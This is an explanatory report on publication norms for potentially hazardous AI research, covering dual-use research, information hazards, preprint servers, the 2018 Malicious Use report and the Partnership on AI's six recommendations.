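# Shared Publication Norms for AI Research: Recommendations, Codes, Conference Rules and Review Bodies

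## How AI research is published and what a norm would have to govern

A publication norm is a shared expectation about whether, when and in what form researchers make their work public. AI researchers are generally expected to publish openly, and most results appear quickly in free papers, often with their code. A small share of these results could help someone cause harm, for instance by designing a poison or producing disinformation in bulk. In 2018, a group of researchers published a report on malicious uses of AI and urged the field to reconsider its openness. Companies, conferences and nonprofits have since tried to agree on how to handle potentially harmful results.

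In this debate, publication means more than a journal article. A paper on a public server, a company blog post, a folder of code and a file containing a trained model can all spread the same knowledge. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, uses the word in this broad sense in its 2021 recommendations, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*.

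### Dual-use research and information hazards

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but yields results that someone could also use to cause harm. For example, the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that searched for new medicines and penalized any molecule it predicted to be toxic. While preparing a talk for an arms control conference in Switzerland, its researchers reversed the penalty so that the software rewarded toxicity. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of the molecules, and according to a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the exercise showed how easily a user can redirect a drug-design tool but left open whether they would be as poisonous as predicted.

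By this definition a great deal of AI research is dual-use, and a norm that covered all of it would cover much of the field. Life scientists in the United States use a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that can reasonably be expected to produce something directly usable to seriously threaten public health and safety. Even that category proved hard to apply widely. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) pointed out in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that US policies at the time covered only research on 15 listed agents and toxins at federally funded institutions. For AI, the Partnership on AI found no consensus on which research counts as risky.

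An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this definition, and his *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a capable developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, which shows an adversary where to look. A visible attempt to suppress an idea also creates this hazard, because it signals that the idea is valuable.

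Microsoft researchers ran into such a hazard in 2023. They used AI protein-design tools to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as ricin, and found in computer tests that these versions evaded the screening software that DNA synthesis companies use to check orders. The finding was true and useful to defenders, but it also described a weakness that attackers could use. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that the team worked confidentially with synthesis companies and biosecurity organizations for ten months and delayed publication until improved screening was in wide use. Telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public is called coordinated disclosure. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and a nonprofit holds the sensitive data and code, which it releases only to applicants whom an expert committee approves. In Bostrom's terms, this arrangement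 contains the data hazard but not the idea hazard, since anyone can now read that AI tools can disguise a toxin from screening software.

### Integrity, research ethics and downstream consequences

Most of the many rules that scientists already work under do not cover cases like these, because they address other problems. In an appendix on terminology, the Partnership on AI separates issues that people in the field often conflate.

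Research integrity requires researchers to work honestly and transparently, which includes not inventing data, describing their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and disclosing who funded the work. Research ethics concerns how they treat people during a study. In AI, that includes obtaining training data with consent, keeping personal data secure, and considering the welfare of the workers who label data. Downstream consequences are the later effects on society, which usually arise when somebody applies the results.

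The toxic-molecule exercise shows why the difference matters. Even if its researchers reported every number truthfully and involved no human subjects, the risk of someone copying them would be just as large. An institutional review board, the committee that approves federally funded research on people in the United States, would have had little to object to, because such boards generally consider only risks to participants. Much AI research also falls outside their remit because it is privately funded or relies on second-hand data.

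Research integrity and caution about consequences can also conflict. The Partnership on AI counts releasing code as a practice of research integrity, but withholding code is one of the most common ways to limit misuse. Confusion between the categories has also had practical effects. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors in 2020 to discuss the "broader impacts" of their work, some took this to mean its benefits, others only its harms, and others everything from data handling to workplace culture.

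### Why machine learning publishes openly

Machine learning has a strong norm of openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence* over its plan to charge readers for access, and the growing number of conferences that demand code and data. Openness spreads the benefits of research widely and lets groups build on each other's work. It also gives outsiders some view of the work inside company laboratories, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, regard as necessary for holding those laboratories to account.

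Restraint in publishing is also risky, because secrecy could leave a few rich companies and countries in control of AI. A company may also cite misuse as a pretext for protecting its commercial advantage.

Individual researchers have more immediate motives to share their work, such as getting papers accepted. In the conference data behind *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), papers that came with code or data had an acceptance rate of about 44%, compared with 33% for papers without. These figures give authors no reason to withhold either, although better papers may simply be more likely to come with code.

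AI researchers usually stop well short of full disclosure. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers always publish a complete running system, and that laboratories already choose what to release, when and to whom, often for commercial or practical reasons. A publication norm would govern the same choices for different reasons. Staged release, for example, changes the timing by having a developer publish a system in steps and watch for misuse between them.

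### Who can stop a result from becoming public

Researchers make the first decision, sometimes together with a cautious employer. Google said in 2019 that it reviews its research for potential abuse before sharing it. Companies rarely publish the details of these reviews, and the Partnership on AI concluded that outsiders often cannot tell how much the reviewers consider effects on society. Universities generally had no equivalent process beyond their review boards.

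Most AI papers then go to a preprint server, a website where authors post papers without waiting for peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before formal publication. The main one is arXiv. Its volunteer moderators look at each submission before it appears and can decline it, chiefly for lack of scholarly quality or interest. Smith and Sandbrink compared server policies and found that bioRxiv and medRxiv, which serve biology and medicine, screened for dangerous material. They found no mention of dual use, safety or security in arXiv's description of its moderation, and they knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv had refused over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. Careful screening for hazards would also be a lot of work for volunteers. The estimates in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) add up to about 153,000 computer science papers on arXiv in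 2025, or more than 400 a day.

Conferences are the field's most prestigious outlets, and their program chairs can reject a paper for any reason their rules allow, but they control only their own proceedings. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to figures collected in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). The other 16,000 or so could still be published elsewhere.

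Journal editors have more time and can negotiate changes to a paper as well as decide whether to publish it. In 2014, after editors, authors and branches of the US government had conferred, two manuscripts about a new botulinum toxin appeared without some of the genetic information. But computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, so journal editors review relatively little of their work.

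A company decides what to publish on its own blog without outside approval, and a post may announce a finding and launch a product at once. The Partnership on AI notes that in AI there is often no clear line between the two. Code repositories such as GitHub let authors upload files directly. The operator can remove a file later, but not the copies that other people have already downloaded. Smith and Sandbrink proposed that repositories require uploaders to declare that their uploads have no dual-use potential. This check would depend on the uploader's honesty and foresight.

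Model weights are the numbers that a system acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Only the developer can withhold the weights, and it can still let outsiders use the model through an online interface, where it can limit what they do. Withholding works only while nobody else can build an equivalent model. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a program that generated plausible text, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile.

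Delaying publication can still be useful. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people who can apply its contents but could not have discovered them, and that who these people are depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts who had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because an expert could reconstruct it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford the training. A norm that covers only "papers" therefore omits code and weights, which matter most to misusers with little skill or money.

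### When the preprint comes first

A rule at any one of these points is easy to bypass if the result has already passed through another. Suppose a conference appoints reviewers to look for hazardous work. An author posts a paper on arXiv in the week of the submission deadline, and within days it is part of a permanent public record. If the reviewers find the paper dangerous months later and the conference rejects it, the author loses a publication credit, but readers already have the paper.

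This order of events has been common for years. Wang et al. (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, matched 457 submissions to the 2020 edition of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, with papers on arXiv. Of these, 416 had been posted before the conference announced its decisions. The figures exclude submissions that never appeared on arXiv and any posted after data collection stopped in February 2020. Over the four years from 2017, the share was lower, at 948 of 1,158, or about four in five.

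Authors have good reasons to post preprints before peer review. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described preprinting as a norm of their community. Interviewees mentioned visibility, careers and the fear that a rival would publish the same idea first, since a dated preprint establishes priority. The sample is small, but *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* also suggests an advantage to preprinting. It found that papers on arXiv did better at review than papers that were not, though this may be partly because authors are keener to post strong papers.

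Conferences could forbid early posting, and some have tried to do so to protect anonymous review. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but a preprint reveals them. In surveys of two 2021 conferences by Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), more than a third of reviewers admitted searching online for a paper assigned to them. One researcher told Zhou and colleagues that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, used to bar authors from posting or promoting a paper for about two months before submission. It has since dropped the rule. The association has real power over careers, yet it gave up a short delay meant to protect its own review process, which suggests that a longer delay for public safety would meet considerable resistance.

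Preprint servers may be a better place for a rule. There are few large ones, so Smith and Sandbrink suggested they agree that if one server flagged a paper as potentially dangerous, the others would decline it until suitable reviewers had examined it. Authors could still post on a personal website, so funders or employers would need to steer them towards the cooperating servers.

### Advice, policy, conditions of access and law

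Publication norms differ in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Strength | What it is | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A recommendation from a body with no authority over the researcher | Criticism at most |
| Stated policy | A rule that an organization announces for its own work | Embarrassment, or discipline for an employee; the organization can rewrite the rule |
| Condition of access | A rule attached to something the researcher wants, such as a conference place, an account or a grant | Loss of that thing |
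| Law | A rule that a state enforces | Legal penalties within the state's reach |

The Partnership on AI's recommendations are advice. Google has a stated policy of reviewing research before release, and it makes the judgment in each case itself.

After a flood of review articles and opinion papers, many of them written with AI, arXiv began to require proof of peer review before accepting such papers in computer science, as The Decoder reported. Authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). Both rules protect quality, and they show that a preprint server can set conditions on access and impose a real penalty. But they depend on evidence that is easy to check, such as an acceptance letter or a citation to a paper that does not exist. A moderator has no evidence this clear when deciding whether a new method would help an attacker.

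Law is the strongest form of norm, and it has governed publication in at least one scientific field. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until the government formally declassified it, whichever journal or laboratory it came from.

A binding norm is backed by a sanction that an unwilling researcher or company cannot easily avoid. Law usually meets this test within a country's borders. A condition of access binds only people who have no good substitute for what they would lose, so the same rule can bind one author and not another. For example, rejection by NeurIPS is a serious matter for a doctoral student looking for a first job, but a company can publicize its result immediately on its own website.

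## The 2018 Malicious Use report and its case for rethinking openness

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) urged AI researchers to reconsider their openness. It set out to forecast how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm others, and to propose ways of preventing it. Its recommendations were advice, since the authors had no power over what others published. Most of the 26 authors worked at universities and policy institutes, and three were at OpenAI, which held back GPT-2 a year later.

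The report grew out of a two-day workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. On the first day, specialists in AI, robotics and cybersecurity gave talks, and participants then discussed possible attacks and defenses. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. The report appeared a year later, after further research. It was mainly meant to identify ideas worth investigating, and it acknowledges that its co-authors still disagreed on many points.

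The Malicious Use report covered only deliberate harm, using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. One of its main examples was spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim, often by posing as a friend or colleague. Researching the victim and writing something believable takes skill. If software did that work, more people could attempt the fraud, against many more victims, perhaps without speaking their language.

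The report makes four high-level recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing malicious uses.
- Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence their priorities and norms, and contact those concerned when they foresee harmful applications.
- The field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
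- A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

None of these asks anyone to withhold a result. The authors raised that possibility as the second of four research priorities, under the heading "Exploring Different Openness Models".

### The argument for holding some results back

The argument starts from the claim that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. For example, people can use a program that finds flaws in software either to repair the flaws or to exploit them. Researchers therefore cannot avoid the problem just by refusing to build weapons.

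AI techniques also spread quickly, and other groups often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. If researchers share every new capability by default, they give better tools to malicious users as well as to everyone else.

Computer security offers a precedent for less open publication, since coordinated disclosure of serious software flaws is common in that field. AI researchers also sometimes withheld results, but usually to protect intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues concluded that public safety might sometimes be a reason too, and asked whether researchers should withhold some findings or only delay publishing them.

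The premises support only this modest conclusion. They show that openness has drawbacks, but not that these outweigh the benefits for any particular finding. The authors left that comparison open, but thought restrictions might do little damage to openness if they affected very few papers, as in biotechnology. If restrictions became common, they thought the field would need new institutions.

The comparison with computer security is the weakest part of the report's argument. A software flaw usually has an owner who can repair it, so a delay in publication gives the owner time and can end when the repair is ready. Microsoft's protein-design team, for instance, could wait for better screening software. But no one can patch people's tendency to believe a convincing fake video. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, objected that some dangerous AI findings may have no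 equivalent of a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe later made a related criticism, that the wider debate had borrowed its conclusions from computer security too readily. They argued that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that no one can assume the same of AI research.

If no defense is possible, a short delay achieves less, and the real choice is between publishing and withholding indefinitely. Hagendorff drew the stricter conclusion that researchers have an ethical duty not to pursue or publish work in certain areas. The analogy works better for flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a classifier misreading images altered to fool it. Brundage and colleagues discussed confidential reporting of these flaws as a separate proposal, though they were unsure what "patching" would mean for an AI system.

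### Four candidate mechanisms

The report proposes four mechanisms for further study. An appendix discusses three of them in detail, along with lessons from other fields.

**Pre-publication risk assessment** means considering what would happen if a capability became widely available, then deciding how much to publish. Researchers can give a vague description, an outline of the program, or the full source code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less they share, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which hinders misuse but also slows legitimate research.

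The authors' example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was then preparing to offer. Full publication might be too risky because criminals could use the software for fraud, but security researchers could also use it to test defenses. The appendix suggests that an institution could hold such work until safeguards were ready and preserve the researchers' claim to have made the discovery first, which is one of the main reasons for publishing early. Someone would still have to decide which work to hold, and the authors asked whether anyone could confidently predict which capabilities people would abuse. Hagendorff noted that scientists may downplay risks to get their work published.

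**Central access licensing** lets people use a system on the provider's computers without receiving its code. In 2018 companies already sold image recognition and similar services this way. The provider can limit how fast anyone uses the system, which makes large-scale attacks harder. It can also forbid malicious uses in its terms, which gives it grounds for legal action. However, a determined user may be able to reconstruct a model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. Central access also keeps the technology from well-intentioned researchers and concentrates power in the companies that run it. Some workshop participants considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI.

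**Sharing among vetted organizations** would give only a limited group access to hazardous results. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from cybersecurity, where companies exchange information about attacks through information sharing and analysis centers. An AI group might share a tool suited to automated hacking only with members that had good security and accepted random inspections by each other or an agreed outside agency. Several organizations could then examine the tool and publish it if they found no harm in wider release. Brundage and colleagues left open how members would qualify and why competitors would trust each other. Hagendorff, who favored similar rules, warned that a partner could abuse the others' trust, and observed that machine learning had no such infrastructure for its potentially harmful effects on society.

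**Borrowing from other dual-use fields** is the least specific of the proposals. The appendix mentions biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cryptography, whose controls range from voluntary review before publication to export laws. The authors also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as an example of scientists taking the lead. They regarded cryptography as a warning, because governments had struggled to control encryption algorithms and network security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports. Like cryptography, AI consists largely of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware, has many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore try the same controls on AI, which the authors thought they should perhaps avoid.

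The report specifies no penalty for researchers who ignore these arrangements. A company can enforce terms of access to its own system, but not to a rival's. The appendix includes the question of how the community could adopt risk assessment without regulation, but no answer to it.

### Safety as a pretext for secrecy

Brundage and colleagues cautioned that any policy reducing openness should take account of the benefits of openness. They also feared that companies would use safety as a pretext for commercial secrecy, so they asked anyone adopting a more restrictive practice to state the reasons publicly and let others judge them. They pointed to biologists' debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to study a threat, as a model of healthy discussion.

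Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and one of the report's 26 authors, developed this safeguard in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She argued that a developer can describe what a system does and explain why it is withholding parts of it. Outsiders can then compare the stated risk with the commercial benefit of secrecy. If the reasons are plainly weak, public criticism will embarrass the developer and help clarify the norm.

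This would expose a crude pretext but works less well when the facts are in dispute. People who cannot use a system have to rely largely on its developer's account of what it can do. OpenAI published its reasons for withholding GPT-2, but critics still accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established processes and institutions to govern such decisions, so that a laboratory could not decide alone that its research was too dangerous to share.

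### What the disagreement was about

Some statements of principle endorsed both openness and caution without explaining how to choose between them. Whittlestone and Ovadya gave the example of the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. Its prudence principle recommends restricting access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. But its democratic participation principle says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all," so a researcher with a dangerous result cannot follow both.

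Whittlestone and Ovadya accepted that some people value openness for its own sake and would oppose any restriction. They suspected, however, that most disagreements came from different beliefs about the facts, and they identified three kinds:

| Belief about | Reason for restraint | Reason for openness |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Malicious users could cause serious harm | Secrecy could give a few rich groups and countries control of AI |
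| Efficacy | Delay gives others time to build defenses | Another group will probably release the same thing |
| Future needs | Much more dangerous systems may arrive soon, so the field should practice now | Such systems are far off, so new procedures can wait |

Two researchers who care equally about openness may therefore disagree about a release because one expects a rival to publish within a month. The distinction is useful because evidence can change such expectations. For instance, someone could measure how often and how quickly other groups reproduce withheld results.

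Hagendorff addressed the belief about efficacy by answering the common argument that "someone else will" do the work anyway. One reply was that moral behavior spreads by imitation, so a researcher who holds back may lead others to do the same. The supporting studies include work on solar panels and sustainable diets, which is thin evidence about scientists competing to publish first. The other reply, that a rival might make the discovery but is not certain to, is more convincing. How much restraint achieves then depends on how likely the rival is to do so, and Hagendorff conceded that in many cases dangerous methods would become available sooner or later. Society should therefore prepare for them as well as try to limit their spread.

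The 2018 report describes a case in which restrictions partly succeeded. In late 2017, people began using face-swapping software to put other people's faces into pornographic videos, and Reddit and other websites then restricted discussion of the technique. Brundage and colleagues thought these restrictions had probably slowed the software's spread, at least among less sophisticated users. They had no measurements of this, but their judgment fits their wider view that restrictions work better against people with little skill than against determined and well-funded attackers.

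### Choosing what to withhold, and who decides

Hagendorff used the term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. People may object to the knowledge itself, to the methods used to obtain it, or to the consequences of making it public. Hagendorff considered only the consequences, and proposed judging them by how large and how near the possible harm was, how easily others could get the knowledge, how much skill they would need, and how aware people were of the danger.

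Researchers were already making these judgments individually and inconsistently. In 2019 the developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published only an outline of its code because they thought full release could harm the poker community and online poker companies. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, by contrast, published a study in which neural networks predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs. They warned that the technique threatened gay people's privacy and safety, but argued that withholding the findings would deprive people of the chance to protect themselves. John Leuner later replicated the work and chose not to disclose his data source.

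Hagendorff concluded that the field should limit how researchers share findings rather than which legitimate questions they pursue. This is in tension with the duty to avoid research in certain areas. Hagendorff partly reconciled the two by allowing limits only on very specific applied work and exempting foundational research because it has too many possible uses. Hagendorff acknowledged that even these limits would restrict scientific freedom.

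Hagendorff suggested that journal editors could reject or delay a dangerous paper, but recognized that preprint servers would let authors bypass them. When mathematicians were asked whether they would publish an algorithm that could break encryption, a typical answer was that they would post it on arXiv immediately. Hagendorff also proposed a state AI agency to manage sensitive findings.

Crootof offered a longer list of ten factors, including who might be harmed, how likely and how permanent the harm is, whether victims would find out and be able to seek redress, and what society would lose if the research stayed secret. The list is broader than OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, which concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias, but it does not assign weights to the factors.

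Crootof pointed out that a strict rule of caution could paralyze the field and deprive people of beneficial technology. The argument for such a rule is that researchers can release a result later but cannot take it back, and that they cannot foresee every misuse. Crootof preferred principles that researchers agree on before a difficult case arises, when self-interest has less influence on their judgment.

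Whittlestone and Ovadya divided the practical problem into five questions:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. When should researchers use each option?
3. What process should lead to the decision?
4. Who should take part?
5. Who should manage and pay for the system?

A laboratory might combine several options, for instance by releasing a paper now, the code in six months, and the model only to selected partners. The 2018 report discussed such options much more than it discussed who should choose between them. Crootof listed possible decision-makers, ranging from the research team to an international organization, and suggested that different harms might need different bodies. She also proposed ways to encourage compliance, including legal liability for harm and grants that depend on a thorough risk assessment.

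### Attackers' access since 2018

Brundage and colleagues predicted that if cutting-edge research stayed widely open for another five years, attackers would become significantly more able to cause harm with digital and robotic systems. They expected developers and regulators to limit access more, but doubted that restricting code alone would fully work, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could steal the code.

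The five years ended in early 2023, but the report did not define a significant increase, so nobody can score the prediction exactly. Later evidence on cyberattacks points in the same direction. The main official source is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Its makers had designed it for red teaming, which means attacking a system to test its defenses. The software made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. This is closer to the 2018 report's prediction that AI would expand existing threats than to its prediction of entirely new ones.

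The rise was also recent. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

Open release appears to have contributed to the attacks, though the evidence concerns models and tools rather than papers. The agency linked the attacks to widely available hacking software, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin's account does not link any attack to a published research paper or show that withholding one would have prevented it.

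These findings also show the limits of central access licensing. An attacker who downloads an open model does not need the provider's service, and an illegal reseller can supply access to people whom the provider would refuse. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* described open models as approaching the hacking abilities of leading American companies' systems. Brundage and colleagues had asked whether people without access to a central service could develop the same technology independently. By 2026, many cyberattackers no longer needed to, because they could download a capable model.

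## The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested several ways of handling hazardous AI research but left open who should develop them. The Partnership on AI took up the work in 2019 and published a white paper with six recommendations, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, on May 6, 2021. The white paper covers deliberate misuse, as the 2018 report did, but also accidents, unintended consequences and the use of systems for unsuitable purposes.

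### Who belongs to the Partnership

The Partnership marked its tenth anniversary in 2026. Its original funders were Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM, and Microsoft. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, companies and nonprofits have equal numbers of board seats. Directors approve the general strategy but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects, and companies do not earmark their main contributions for particular projects.

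The Partnership on AI's annual report *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) counts 95 member organizations: 53 nonprofits, 24 academic bodies, 15 companies and three media organizations. Sixty-eight were in North America. The member list in the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, another leading developer. It includes the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs a large conference, but not NeurIPS or ICLR. Some of the organizations whose habits the Partnership hoped to change are therefore not members. Members have not committed themselves to the white paper either, since it carries a notice that it does not represent the views of any member.

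### Two years of consultation

The work began with a dinner that the Partnership hosted with OpenAI in March 2019, soon after OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as software that generated video or found security flaws, along with its code, training data and trained model. The organizers concluded that a company could probably delay a result but not suppress it, because other laboratories might be close behind, and that it made more sense to ask what defenses people could build during the delay. Many guests also thought it was easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it.

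A survey of 20 AI researchers after the dinner found three camps. One favored openness in almost all cases, another saw a use for review before publication, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that if the field restricted openness, everyone should follow the same rules. The sample was small and, as the organizers said, unscientific.

The Partnership on AI gave examples on its project page of what could go wrong otherwise. A team might withhold its training data as a precaution, and a conference that requires public data might then reject its paper. A company might delay a system while it builds safeguards, and a competitor might meanwhile launch a similar system without any. In a 2020 job advertisement, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, the Partnership said that poor coordination and a lack of resources were the main obstacles to better practice.

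The Partnership also asked the public to rate 13 possible measures through an online form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, on a scale that began at "actively harmful". The measures ranged from an interactive tool for assessing risks to a campaign for regulating AI publication. The campaign did not become one of the six recommendations. Staff also organized a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 and studied disputes in other fields. The Partnership's *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020) covers one of these disputes, about a mutant bird flu virus.

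### The Montreal institute's proposals

On May 13 and 20, 2020 the Partnership held two public consultations with another nonprofit, which published its own conclusions that September. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) contains six proposals:

- Publishers should use benchmarks or outside expert panels to decide what to publish, and keep a record of papers they reject as too risky.
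- They should allow extra pages for negative results.
- A network of peers should assess new AI models by imagining their effects on people in different social positions.
- All conferences and journals should require broader impact statements.
- Researchers should publish the results they expect from a project, including its social effects, before they begin.
- Peer reviewers should consider risk, and riskier papers should face stricter requirements.

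For the last proposal, the institute sketched a scoring method. Reviewers would use a list of risks, each weighted by how dangerous it is. Each reviewer would estimate the likelihood of every relevant risk on a scale from 0 to 5, multiply each estimate by the risk's weight, and add up the results. The paper's score would be the average of the reviewers' totals. If the score exceeded a set threshold, the publisher could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions.

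The method is simple, but the results depend heavily on the weights. A paper with one catastrophic risk, given a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 1, would score 10 points. A paper with four minor risks, each given a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 5, would score 20 and receive more scrutiny, although the first paper could do far more damage. The institute proposed no weights or threshold, so it left the hardest judgments to whoever adopted the method.

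The institute also worried that publishers might use safety as an excuse to suppress inconvenient findings or work by marginalized researchers. It suggested an appeals procedure and a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. Such a list would expose bias, but it would also create what Bostrom called an attention hazard by showing attackers which papers experts considered most dangerous.

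Another worry was that rejected research would move to a "black market" where nobody would criticize it. The institute thought this unlikely, because AI researchers need recognized publications to advance their careers. But most of them already post preprints, so a rejected paper will often be public anyway.

### What researchers should do

Both organizations wanted authors to discuss the consequences of their work and peer reviewers to read those discussions. The Partnership's advice is more detailed about who should do what, and at which stage.

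The Partnership's first recommendation is that authors report three additional things in their papers, whether or not a publisher requires it. As an example, it uses research into better ways to swap faces in video. Film studios could use such a method for digital effects, but abusers could use it to put people into pornographic videos without their consent.

The first is how much the paper contributes and what the work is for. The face-swapping team would explain how far its method improves on earlier ones, name film effects as a legitimate use, and mention software that can detect manipulated video, so that readers could weigh the benefits against the risks. The team would also discuss downstream consequences, including abusive videos. It would report how much computing power it used, which helps others reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact. This figure also indicates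 who could copy the method, since many more people could do so if it took one graphics card for a day than if it took a data center.

The Partnership wanted researchers to do this because they know their own work best. It recognized that many feel unqualified to predict social effects and did not expect a complete list of harms. It hoped they would improve with practice.

The second recommendation is to make such discussion a normal part of research, well before anyone prepares a paper. Researchers could hold seminars on possible consequences, consult colleagues in other disciplines or write fictional accounts of how people might use their work. The face-swapping team might invite a lawyer who represents victims of image-based abuse. The Partnership's project page lists questions to start with, such as why the team might look back a year later and regret publishing, or regret not publishing.

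### What research leaders should do

The third recommendation is for managers, principal investigators and other leaders to review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans. The review could be a formal approval process or a regular conversation, with more thorough scrutiny for high-stakes work or major advances. The leader of the face-swapping project might ask whether film effects require a method that works from a few photographs of a stranger. A method that needs hours of footage from a cooperating actor could serve a studio just as well and be much less useful to an abuser.

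The Partnership thought that conferences and journals would rarely need to withhold a paper if teams dealt with risks this early. It accepted that an informal process would be less rigorous than an institutional review board, but expected it to be more flexible and less burdensome.

The fourth recommendation is to commend researchers who identify negative consequences. Researchers may keep quiet because they fear losing funding, having a paper rejected, or being overtaken by a rival during a long review. If a junior member of the face-swapping team discovers that its videos fool existing detection software, the team's leader should treat this as a valuable finding, even if it delays the paper.

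### What conferences and journals should do

The Partnership pointed out that conferences and journals have reputations to protect, besides their influence over careers. In June 2020 a large group of researchers wrote an open letter to the publisher Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had said that Springer would publish the paper, but Springer said it had only been considering the paper for a conference and had rejected it.

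The fifth recommendation is that peer reviewers assess how well authors engage with downstream consequences, much as they already assess how well authors engage with earlier research. A reviewer of the face-swapping paper could criticize it for mentioning only film studios. If the authors discussed abuse thoroughly and cited the relevant work, the reviewer should count that in the paper's favor.

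Under the sixth recommendation, a separate group of experts from several disciplines, rather than the reviewer, would consider whether to publish papers that are otherwise good enough to accept but seem to pose a significant risk. The group would look for a safe way to publish at least part of the work, for instance by removing details, releasing it in stages or giving code only to vetted people. In the face-swapping case, the group might publish the general method and give the trained model only to researchers who build detection software.

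The Partnership's project page describes further options for timing. Authors could announce a release date in advance or wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. To protect their claim to priority while they wait, they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper that does not reveal its contents. They could later use it to prove the paper existed when they published the hash.

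### Proportionate effort and separate decisions

The Partnership wanted authors to put effort into discussing consequences in proportion to what their paper contributes. Thousands of papers on face recognition share the same risk of oppressive surveillance, and it would do little good for every author to describe it again. Authors were instead to concentrate on what their own work newly makes possible. For a small improvement, they could write a short statement and cite a fuller discussion elsewhere, while a breakthrough would need a substantial discussion of its own.

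The Montreal institute would have increased the requirements with a paper's risk instead. The difference matters when a small technical advance has large effects. For example, if face-swapping software takes a week to produce a convincing video and a minor improvement cuts this to an hour, casual abuse becomes much easier. The Partnership foresaw such cases and argued that the separate risk review should handle them, because asking authors to repeat well-known harms would achieve little. It also wanted authors to discuss the change when their work makes a technology vastly more scalable. However, somebody still has to notice when an apparently minor paper needs the separate review.

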